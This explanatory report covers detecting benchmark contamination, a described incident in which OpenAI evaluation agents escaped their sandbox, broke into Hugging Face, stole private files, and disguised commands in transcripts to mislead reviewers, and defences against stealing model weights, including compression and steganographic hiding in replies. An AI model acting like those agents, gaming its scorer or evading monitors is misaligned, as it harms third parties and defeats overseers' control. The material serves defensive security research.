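Here `μ` and `σ` are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all the tokens that could come next, with each token weighted by the probability the model assigns it. In the earlier "The meeting was" example, "short" (66.5%) scores 0.65, "long" (24.5%) scores −0.88 and "odd" (9.0%) scores −2.42. As before, the software averages the lowest *k*% of the scores.

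These tests have a poor record. Michael Duan and colleagues ran several of them in 2024 on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and in most settings they did barely better than guessing. A large model is usually trained on a text only once or a few times among hundreds of billions of tokens, which changes the probabilities it assigns to that text very little. Many texts outside the training data also resemble texts in it, since people reuse phrases.

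Duan's group also found that earlier successes partly reflected how researchers had built their comparisons. If all the seen texts are older than all the unseen ones, a test can do well by detecting differences in date and topic. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that scores based on probabilities separate seen and unseen texts poorly. It proposes training the model briefly on texts it has certainly not seen and measuring how much each score changes.

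Newer methods rely on different traces of training. *Gap-K%* compares each token with the model's top prediction, and *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) uses gradients, which indicate how training on a text would change the model's weights. *Gap-K%* needs the model's probabilities and the gradient method needs its weights, so an outsider testing a hosted model may be unable to use either.

A test that is weak on single questions can still be useful for a whole benchmark. Suppose its AUROC on single questions is only 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the average scores of 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen questions will differ by about four standard errors, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But the unseen questions must be of the same kind and difficulty as the seen ones, or the test will pick up those differences instead, and few benchmarks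 have 1,000 unpublished questions available for the comparison.

### Planting questions with a known response

Benchmark creators can make contamination easier to detect by planting a few questions that teach a model an unusual response. Cheng and colleagues call their version DyePack, after the dye packets banks hide among banknotes to mark robbers. They add a phrase such as "Trust your intuition-select one!" to some multiple-choice questions and list the same option, say A, as the correct answer to each. A model that trains on the file learns to choose A whenever it sees the phrase, a hidden response that security researchers call a backdoor.

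They tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. One round of training on the original test questions raised the model's score from 16.1% to 47.5%. In another test, they planted the phrase in a tenth of the questions. After one round of training, the model chose the planted answer on 97.5% of the questions containing the phrase, up from 9.2% before training.

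A single backdoor isn't enough for an accusation, because some models favour one option when they don't know the answer. If that option happens to be A, an innocent model looks guilty. With ten options and a randomly chosen target, this happens 10% of the time. The full method therefore uses several phrases and draws a target for each at random. A backdoor counts as active if the model's most frequent answer to questions with that phrase is the target. For a model that has never seen the file, the chance that at least τ of *B* backdoors are active, with *K* options, is

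`P = Σ_(i=τ..B) C(B, i) · (1/K)^i · (1 − 1/K)^(B−i)`

where `C(B, i)` is the number of ways to choose *i* backdoors out of *B*. With eight backdoors and ten options, seven or more are active by chance in about 7 out of ten million cases. This holds whatever habits the model has, because the creators drew the targets without reference to it.

Cheng and colleagues tested five openly available models. When MMLU-Pro contained eight backdoors, four of the contaminated models activated all eight and the fifth activated seven, while no clean model activated more than one. The method also works for questions with free-form answers if the benchmark's creators sort possible answers into groups, for example by their opening words. With six backdoors of this kind, the researchers flagged every contaminated model at a false-positive rate of 0.127%.

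The tester only needs the model's answers, so the method also works on hosted models. But in the main experiments the models trained only on the test set. In ordinary training a benchmark is a tiny part of the data, so the effect may be much weaker. Someone who cheats deliberately can search for odd repeated phrases and delete the questions that contain them, and paraphrasing the questions may remove the phrases by accident. The creators also have to keep the list of planted questions secret, so anyone else who scores a model on the published file gets a slightly wrong result. The method doesn't help with benchmarks that are already public.

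### Answers found during the test

A model with clean training data can still cheat if it has internet access. BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions, requires models to search the web for obscure facts, so testers can't cut off that access. Anthropic initially reported that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.97% correctly. On 6 March 2026 it lowered the figure to 83.73% because an improved check found three more cases in which the model reached the answer in an unintended way.

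Anthropic also tested several copies of the model working together, and the improved check found 11 cases. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, so a model that finds a leaked answer may not have needed it. Anthropic made the same kind of correction for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got only five of 11 such questions right on the second attempt.

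When Anthropic tested a model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, it stopped the model's search tools from opening pages on a blocklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read every transcript and flagged those in which the model seemed to have found a page discussing the exam's questions or answers. People read the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. A better check later found three cases that the first had missed.

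The corrections were small, at most 0.7 percentage points in the single-model BrowseComp tests, but they cover only the cases that Anthropic found. A blocklist covers only known pages, and a reviewer can miss an answer that the model got from an unexpected source. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, its models have also mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history.

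### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and ran each model as an agent, working on its own with software tools in an isolated environment. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and, more prominently, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

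Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents communicated by turning a shared service for installing software into a message board. On 8 July they used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that people had carelessly left public and, from 11 to 13 July, used these and other flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems.

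The agents took private benchmark files, rows from private datasets, login credentials and four private code repositories. The benchmark files came from CyberGym, another cybersecurity test, and included archives of 16 and 731 megabytes. One agent encrypted the smaller archive and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. Scanning for the archive's hash wouldn't have detected any of the parts.

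OpenAI and outside investigators disagree about what the agents were mainly looking for. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions online, and Fortune (2026) likewise describes a search for ExploitGym answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring software worked.

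METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code, called a flag, that it could obtain by breaking into the target. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. But they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up a transcript check, so the flags alone would have been enough. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would show how the scoring worked.

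METR's evidence is also limited, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The attacking agents may also have had different motives, since there were about 700 of them and OpenAI reports that some were already asking for evaluation material on 8 July.

The companies discovered the theft by investigating intrusions, not by recognising the stolen data. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's own network, which agents were by then attacking. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and the companies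 realised they were investigating the same attack.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. Its software had raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call decided there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. It fixed the flaw they had used and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. The next day, the agents got out through another flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. As in the xAI case, the logs recorded the problem before anyone treated it as serious.

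The incident also shows a weakness in checking transcripts for cheating, the method Anthropic used for its benchmarks. The agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its sample, though every case it saw was a small trial. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The agents described their plans in their written reasoning, so a reviewer who read it could still have caught them.

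OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before they happen, on some of the transcripts. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew these runs contained an attack and didn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have stopped.

### Keeping tests private

The obvious way to prevent contamination is to keep some questions unpublished. For ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation publishes some puzzles for practice and scores models on others that it withholds.

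This arrangement limited the damage from a mistake by Anthropic. The company had written that Claude Opus 4.5 had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model had also trained on the public test puzzles. Anthropic replaced a chart of public test scores with the foundation's results on puzzles that the model had not trained on.

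A private set can also reveal contamination of the public one. Suppose the creators randomly divide 800 questions into two halves and publish only one. A model that scores 85% on the public half and 70% on the private half has a gap of 15 percentage points. The standard error is

`√(0.85 × 0.15 / 400 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 400) ≈ 0.029`

or 2.9 points, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. The comparison works even if the model trained on translated or paraphrased questions, because it measures the effect on the score and doesn't look for copied text. But it can't detect a leak of the private half, since both scores would then be high.

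The private half may leak when people use it. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, but to test a hosted model, they have to send the questions to its provider. Withholding the answers helps, although the provider could have experts work them out. Limiting the number of tests also helps, because a developer that can try a hundred versions of its model and see the score each time will learn something about the questions. A private file can also be stolen from the company that stores it, as the CyberGym archives were from Hugging Face.

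Creators can also write new questions after a model's training has finished. These questions can't be in its training data, although similar ones may be. But good questions are expensive to write, and models trained after their release may have them in their training data. Scores from different months are also hard to compare if the new questions are easier or harder than the old ones.

All these precautions make it harder for outsiders to check the results. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 included GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark about following links in a network. Anthropic found that the suggested scoring method gave zero to some correct answers and that 24 of the answers in an easier part of the test were wrong. It could find these errors because OpenAI had published the questions, answers and scoring method. Anthropic also tested the model's financial skills on about 50 tasks of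 its own that it has not released, so nobody else can look for mistakes in them or run them on a rival's model.

An independent organisation can hold the questions and test every developer's models, as the ARC Prize Foundation does. Readers then have to trust that organisation rather than the company selling the model. The organisation could also publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders could find errors in them, though only after developers had used the scores to decide whether a model was safe to release.

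## Limiting outgoing traffic to expose the theft of weights

A thief can encrypt stolen weights so that no hash matches them, but encryption doesn't make the file smaller. A model with 1.8 trillion weights fills 3.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A customer who reads ten pages of a chatbot's replies a day receives about 30 kilobytes. Sending out the weights therefore takes as many bytes as a day's replies to 120 million such customers. Software that only counts outgoing bytes can detect this.

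A developer can use the count to raise an alarm when servers send more than usual, or to enforce an egress limit, a cap at which the network stops sending data. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, the 3.6 terabytes take at least 36 days to leave, even if nobody is monitoring the traffic.

Traffic from real customers comes in bursts, so a cap on every second would cut them off at busy times. Network engineers often use a scheme in which unused allowance accumulates. If the allowance grows by *r* per day and can never exceed a reserve of *b*, then the most the servers can send in *t* days is

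`b + r·t`

If *r* is 100 gigabytes a day and *b* is 20 gigabytes, the servers can handle a sudden surge in traffic but can't send more than 1,020 gigabytes in ten days.

The cap has to apply to the combined outgoing traffic of all the machines that hold the weights. If 10,000 servers each have a copy and their own limit, a thief who controls all of them can get 3.6 terabytes out by taking only 360 megabytes from each.

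Limiting outgoing traffic does not protect small secrets. The two benchmark archives that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face were 16 and 731 megabytes, and a memo is far smaller. Some weights are small too, since companies often adapt a public model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) gives the example of a 100-megabyte adapter on servers that send out a gigabyte a day. A thief using all of that capacity could take the adapter in 2.4 hours.

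### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company designed these protections for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had this capability.

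Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, most of them familiar from other companies, and singles out the egress limits as experimental. These limits restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic called this first version preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would still find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed.

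The report gives no figure for the limits, so an outsider can't work out how many days they would add to a theft of the weights. But setting them had an immediate benefit, because Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Other controls make the weights harder to reach. An Anthropic employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't open the weights with that account alone. Anthropic also allows only approved software to run on staff computers, which blocks simpler malware.

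In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that listed ten notable controls on weight security, the first of which was limits on outgoing traffic. Several of the others limit the use of stolen passwords and keys. For example, users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and systems reject even valid credentials if the request comes from an unapproved network location.

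Limits on outgoing traffic don't stop someone from using a hosted model without permission, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, because the model's replies are ordinary traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. An outsider told Anthropic about the flaw in April 2026, and Anthropic closed it within a day. Nobody had taken any weights.

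### Can the limit be smaller than the model?

A developer can't set the limit below the amount of data it has to send its customers. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that this amount might be small enough for such a limit to work, at least with a company's best model. He compared the size of the model with the total amount of data its servers will send out over its life.

A common rule of thumb is that a developer gets the most capability from its computing budget by training on about 20 tokens per weight. Customers probably won't put vastly more tokens than that through the model, because if they did, the developer would do better to spend more on training and offer a better model. Most of the tokens customers put through it are prompts and documents for the model to read, which travel into the data centre and so don't use up the limit on outgoing traffic.

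Suppose a model with a trillion weights processes 20 trillion tokens after training, and one in ten is part of a reply. The servers then send out two trillion tokens over the model's life. At two bytes each, these take up four terabytes, while the weights take up two. If the developer could compress the replies to one bit per token, they would take up a quarter of a terabyte. The developer could then limit the total data sent over the model's life to less than the size of the weights, so even a thief who controlled every server couldn't get a full copy out over the network.

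Popular models don't fit this picture well. Companies train many of them on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model is cheaper to run. Such a model has fewer weights to steal and sends out more text. But newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and a developer that keeps this reasoning on its servers sends out less text for the same amount of computing.

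Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about a terabyte in size. A limit on outgoing traffic set just high enough to let customers' text through would then delay a theft by only about a day.

Rinberg's text estimate contains a conversion error. He starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handles about a trillion tokens a day, and converts these to 500 gigabytes at two bytes per token. The correct figure is two terabytes. With the other assumptions unchanged, OpenAI's output rises to four terabytes a day and the delay falls to six hours. A reader's comment under Rinberg's article, working from different figures, estimates one to ten terabytes of replies per data centre per day and weights of one to ten terabytes. These ranges imply that a theft takes between 2.4 hours and ten days.

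These figures apply only if the thief takes over the whole connection. Customers would then receive no replies, and somebody would notice within minutes. A thief who uses a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long. The limit prevents thefts that are too fast for anyone to react to, but staff still have to discover slow ones. They may have a lot of time to do so, and a thief who takes two years ends up with an outdated model.

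### Compressing the replies

If replies take up less space on the way out, the developer can lower the limit. Language models are good at compressing text because they predict it. In a method called arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes up about

`−log₂ p`

bits. After "The meeting was", where "short" had a probability of 66.5%, "long" 24.5% and "odd" 9.0%, they would take 0.6, 2.0 and 3.5 bits, or 1.2 bits on average. Stored as ordinary letters, "short" takes 40 bits.

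The computer that decompresses the replies needs a copy of the predicting model that compressed them, and it has to be outside the traffic limit, where a thief can reach the model more easily. The developer would therefore use a small model that it doesn't mind losing.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far chatbot replies from real conversations can be compressed. Mistral-7B, a small public model, compressed them to 18% of their original size. With adapters trained for different subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, it compressed them to 9%. In Rinberg's example, the delay grows from one day to about five days without the adapters and about ten with them.

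They also tried a method that doesn't preserve the exact wording of answers. Claude Haiku, a small model running outside the traffic limit, attempts a problem and then asks the stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus's replies take only ten bits, compared with roughly 18,000 for its full answer to a competition maths problem. This closed between 23% and 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so checking its work probably helped more than Opus did. If the method always worked, it would lengthen the one-day delay to 250 days, but Rinberg says it isn't ready for use.

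*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) suggests filtering the outgoing text as well. A small language model would flag text it finds very improbable, such as the random-looking characters of an encrypted file. The filter might wrongly flag a great many ordinary replies, and staff could not check them all if each one raised an alarm. These errors would matter less if the developer instead limited how much flagged text could leave. It could let 100 megabytes through every day without anyone reading it, since two terabytes of weights would take 20,000 days to steal at that rate, or about 55 years. To go faster, a thief would have to hide the weights in text that looks normal.

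### How long a hidden theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long that would take. They assume that the thief already controls the server and can read the weights, but can't enter the building. The developer inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the data in replies to customer accounts that the thief also controls. The number of days needed is

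`T = M·c / (E·N·s)`

where

- `M` is the size of the model in bits;
- `c` is the fraction of that size left after compression, so 1 means no compression;
- `E` is the number of bits that each account receives per day;
- `N` is the number of accounts the thief controls;
- `s` is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of discovering the theft each day, the thief finishes undiscovered with probability

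`(1 − p)^T`

For a model of 1.8 trillion weights, *M* is 2.88 × 10^13 bits. Each of 200,000 accounts receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, and a tenth of this can carry hidden data. Together the accounts receive 4.8 billion stolen bits a day, or 600 megabytes, so the theft takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years. If the thief first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes 188 days. If the chance of discovery is 0.1% per day, this compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to about 83%.

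Images and sound change the result far more than compression does. A 1.5-megabyte image contains 50 times as much data as the ten pages. The times below come from the same formula, and all assume 200,000 accounts with a tenth of the data usable.

| What each account receives per day | Amount of data | Time, uncompressed | Time at 1/32 of the size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
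| The same and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of audio | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

With one image a day, the thief succeeds 89% of the time even without compressing anything. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on its own servers and limiting what it can send to the machines that produce images and sound. The language model then sends out only text, such as a description of the picture, so the times in the first row apply again. This requires a separate model to draw the picture.

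Several of the inputs are upper limits. Brown and colleagues get 200,000 accounts by assuming 100 million daily users, of whom a thief could control at most 0.2% without attracting attention. With 2,000 accounts, stealing even the compressed weights would take 18,750 days, or 51 years. The usable tenth is also about the most that research on hiding data in text has achieved.

The daily chance of discovery is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If it is 1% instead of 0.1%, the thief's chance of completing the 188-day theft falls from 83% to 15%. The formula also uses the same daily chance of discovery however many accounts the thief has, although 200,000 fake customers should be easier to spot than 2,000. The formula is useful for seeing which inputs matter, but its estimates of success shouldn't be taken literally.

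### How small can stolen weights get?

Developers already compress weights to run models more cheaply, typically to a half or a quarter of their original size. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues used this approach to achieve much stronger compression in experiments on Qwen2-1.5B, a public model with 1.5 billion weights. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

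The table gives the repaired model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The last two columns cover the text-only theft of the much larger model, with the same degree of compression.

| Bits per weight | Share of original size | MMLU score | Days to steal 1.8 trillion weights | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% | 6,000 | 0.2% |
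| 2.03 | 1/8 | 55.5% | 761 | 47% |
| 1.15 | 1/14 | 54.9% | 431 | 65% |
| 0.58 | 1/28 | 48.4% | 218 | 80% |

The 188-day case assumes only half a bit per weight, less than in any row of the table, and Brown and colleagues call it extreme. A thief who wants a copy nearly as good as the original would need about as many bits per weight as in the second or third row.

Nobody knows whether a model a thousand times larger would compress as well. Qwen2-7B, which has seven billion weights, compressed less successfully. At 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, but it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress and suggest that Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, could shrink to 1/160 of its size. They base this on how closely the compressed weights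 resemble the originals. They didn't test whether the compressed model could still answer questions, and small errors in the weights can add up to large errors in a model's answers.

If the results do hold for large models, a thief can offset what a developer gains by compressing its replies. Compressing replies to a tenth of their size lets the developer make the limit ten times stricter, but a thief who compresses the weights to a fourteenth of their size still gets them out sooner than if neither had compressed anything.

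Developers can do little to prevent this compression. Brown and colleagues trained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but the compressed file was only 3% to 10% larger. At best, this would extend the 188-day theft to 206 days. They also examined a scheme in which the developer keeps changing the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can largely undo the changes in a single layer, although recovering a whole model this way proved much harder. They consider a watermark in the weights more promising, but it only helps to identify a copy after the theft.

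### Which thieves the controls should stop

RAND's 2024 study of weight security ranks defences by the attackers they should withstand.

| Security level | Attackers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

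Anthropic's ASL-3 protections come closest to the third level. They are meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees from stealing weights. Anthropic excludes states that target the company specifically. It also excludes the people best placed to steal the weights, "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

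In principle, a limit on outgoing traffic works against attackers at every level, because it still holds after they have broken in. But they may be able to switch it off, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

One dispute about Anthropic's cloud partners concerns the disks that store its weights. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres therefore hold copies of the weights. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, and that all three companies have staff with physical access to the machines. They argued that a competent team could extract the weights if it had an executive's backing and unlimited time with the hardware. Anthropic's policy doesn't promise protection against sophisticated insiders, but most readers would take "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee. Unless Anthropic also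 counts the cloud companies' staff as insiders, it has made a promise that it probably can't keep.

Anthropic's staff replied that the ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment. One of them understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights, a much smaller group than those who can touch a server, and believed that Anthropic was well protected against everyone else. The company's report also says that partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logs and approval by more than one person. Defenders of the cloud companies add that Amazon, for example, builds its servers so that its own staff cannot log in to customers' machines.

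Even the main critic thought such a theft was unlikely, since it would be a serious crime and could ruin the company's cloud business. The disagreement is mostly about whether Anthropic's policy describes its security accurately. Outsiders can't settle it, because the arrangements with the partners are confidential. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, but its risk report from the same month still excludes sophisticated insiders and defines them the same way.

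The strongest protection against theft over a network is to disconnect the machines from outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could do this within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. The prototypes didn't include matching physical security. Anthropic has since added the physical security of data centres to the improvements it aims to make by July 2027, as it builds more data centres of its own.

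## Checking model responses for hidden data

Even a strict limit on outgoing traffic has to let replies to customers through. A thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in those replies, a technique called steganography. At many points in a reply, several words would fit equally well, so the thief could encode data in which one the server picks, and the reply would still look ordinary to a reader.

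Simple filters catch only careless attempts. Software can search replies for long runs of digits or other strings that look like encoded data, but a thief can express the same data in normal words. A filter for improbable text, like the one described earlier, is better. It measures perplexity:

`perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p_i)`

Here *n* is the number of tokens and `p_i` is the probability that the model gives to token *i*. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. In a string of random characters, each token might have a probability of one in 10,000, which gives a perplexity of 10,000.

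Hidden data can also look like ordinary text. In the earlier example, "short" had a 66.5% probability of following "The meeting was", and "long" had 24.5%. Writing "long" instead of "short" in a ten-token sentence raises the perplexity by only about a tenth, if the other tokens stay equally likely. A model that isn't hiding data also writes "long" about a quarter of the time, so a filter can't treat the word as a sign of theft.

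*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the server's responses match what the model should have generated.

### Repeating a response from its seed

In inference verification, the developer logs each prompt, seed and reply, and later repeats the run on a separate machine that it trusts. Because the seed determines the server's random choices, the repeated run gives the developer an original to compare the reply with, which generated text otherwise lacks. Fixing the seed leaves only one correct next word where "short", "long" and "odd" would otherwise all be legitimate.

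Many servers use a method called Gumbel-Max sampling to get from the seed to a token. The software draws a random number `g_i` for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total:

`token = argmax_i (z_i + T · g_i)`

As in the softmax formula, `z_i` is the token's score and `T` is the temperature. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution and mostly lie between −1 and 3. With this distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability, so customers get the same mix of answers as with any other method of sampling from those probabilities.

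The scores in the example were 2 for "short", 1 for "long" and 0 for "odd". Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed produces the random numbers −0.19, 1.03 and 0.37. Adding these to the scores gives 1.81, 2.03 and 0.37, so the server should write "long". The trusted machine starts from the same seed, generates the same numbers and also selects "long". If the customer received "short", something interfered with the choice.

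The trusted machine reads the prompt together with the reply that the customer received, and works out which token should have followed the text at each position. If it wrote a separate reply instead, the two texts would diverge after the first difference, and the rest of the comparison would be useless. Reading the existing reply also lets the machine check all positions at once, which Rinberg and colleagues say is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating text.

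### Why honest machines disagree

Two uncompromised machines can still produce different tokens, because computers round numbers, which can make the result of an addition depend on its order. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

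A large model performs billions of additions for each token. Their order depends on the type of processor, the software and how many requests the server is handling, and a different order can slightly change the result because of rounding. The effect can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through selected parts of the network, because a tiny change can send a token to a different part.

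Rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so it changes the choice mostly when two totals are nearly tied. In the example, "long" won by 0.22, so a shift of 0.01 would not have changed the choice. If the totals had been 2.030 and 2.025, the same shift could have reversed the result. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured this on four public models. Honest machines disagreed on roughly 10% to 40% of tokens where the totals were closest, and on fewer than 0.1% where the gap was widest.

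Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a similar check in *DiFR* for customers who want to know whether a provider is running the model it advertises. They tested three public models with 8 to 30 billion weights on different processors and software. They write that over 98% of tokens match between machines running the advertised model, but their detailed results range from 95% to almost 100%, with the lowest match for the largest model when the two machines ran different software.

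Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is so likely that it is chosen whatever the random numbers are. A high match rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a server generated the tokens as claimed. Karvonen and colleagues instead score each token by how far its total falls below the highest total, and average the scores over many tokens.

With 300 tokens, this seed-based average almost perfectly separated a server running the original model from one secretly running a four-bit version (an AUROC above 0.999). A simpler check used only the average log probability of the tokens, which is the same information as perplexity. When the dishonest server's temperature was adjusted to bring the average log probability back to normal, the simpler check did hardly better than guessing, but the seed-based check still worked.

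They also compared the models' internal calculations, which revealed the four-bit version within two tokens. On its own, this method can't detect hidden data, because a dishonest server could choose any words and then report the correct calculations for them.

Developers also have an everyday reason to replay responses, which is to find bugs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

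A developer could also prevent the innocent mismatches by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. This gives identical results only if both machines have the same hardware and software, and large services often run on several types of processor.

### How much a thief could still hide

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft of weights as a game. A thief inside the server receives a random string of bits, which stands for the weights, and writes a reply. If a checker flags the reply, the thief loses. Otherwise, an accomplice outside the server has to reconstruct the whole string from the reply. A good checker rarely flags honest replies and leaves the accomplice barely more likely to succeed than by guessing.

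This leads to a limit that holds however clever the thief's code is. If the checker accepts only one token at some position, the thief has no choice there and can't convey anything. If it accepts two, the choice can convey one bit, and if it accepts four, two bits. When the checker accepts `|A_t|` different tokens at position *t*, the whole reply can carry at most

`Σ_t log₂ |A_t|`

bits. Suppose the checker accepts two tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else. A reply of 1,000 tokens can then carry at most 20 bits. A thief who could choose freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would get about 17,000 bits into the same reply.

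To decide which tokens to accept, the software estimates how likely each one would have been to win if rounding had shifted the scores a little. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues give a simple version of the formula:

`score = log Φ(−Δ / (σ·√2))`

Here `Δ` is the distance between the winner's total and the token's total, and `σ` is the assumed size of the shifts. `Φ` is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. With `σ` set to 1, the winner scores −0.69, and a token 3.5 behind it scores −5.

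Rinberg and colleagues label a token "safe" if it scores above a threshold. A token below the threshold is "suspicious" if it is among the model's most likely candidates (the top eight or so) and "dangerous" if it isn't. They added this check of the token's rank because the score alone is unreliable. On Qwen3-30B, a public model with 30 billion weights, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens got the worst possible score.

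Tests of the method used four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, 500 prompts from real conversations, and replies of up to 500 tokens. With the method in place on Qwen3-30B, a thief could hide less than 0.5% as much data in the replies as someone who chose every token freely. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

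The paper gives two different false-positive rates. The abstract gives 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The graphs of the results use a percentage scale, so they support 0.01%, which is one honest token in 10,000. Because this rate is per token, about 5% of honest 500-token replies will contain at least one false positive if the errors are independent. A developer that checked a million such replies a day would get nearly 50,000 false alarms.

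The 200-fold slowdown is also measured against a thief who can send any token, including gibberish that a perplexity filter would catch. A thief whose replies must be statistically indistinguishable from the model's own can hide at most as many bits as a perfect compressor would need to store those replies. The probabilities that Karvonen and colleagues report for Qwen3-30B imply a limit of about 0.4 bits per token. At that rate, the one-day theft would take about 44 days without replay, and replay would make it only four or five times longer. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different prompts. However, the 0.5% is an upper limit, and real attacks would probably achieve less.

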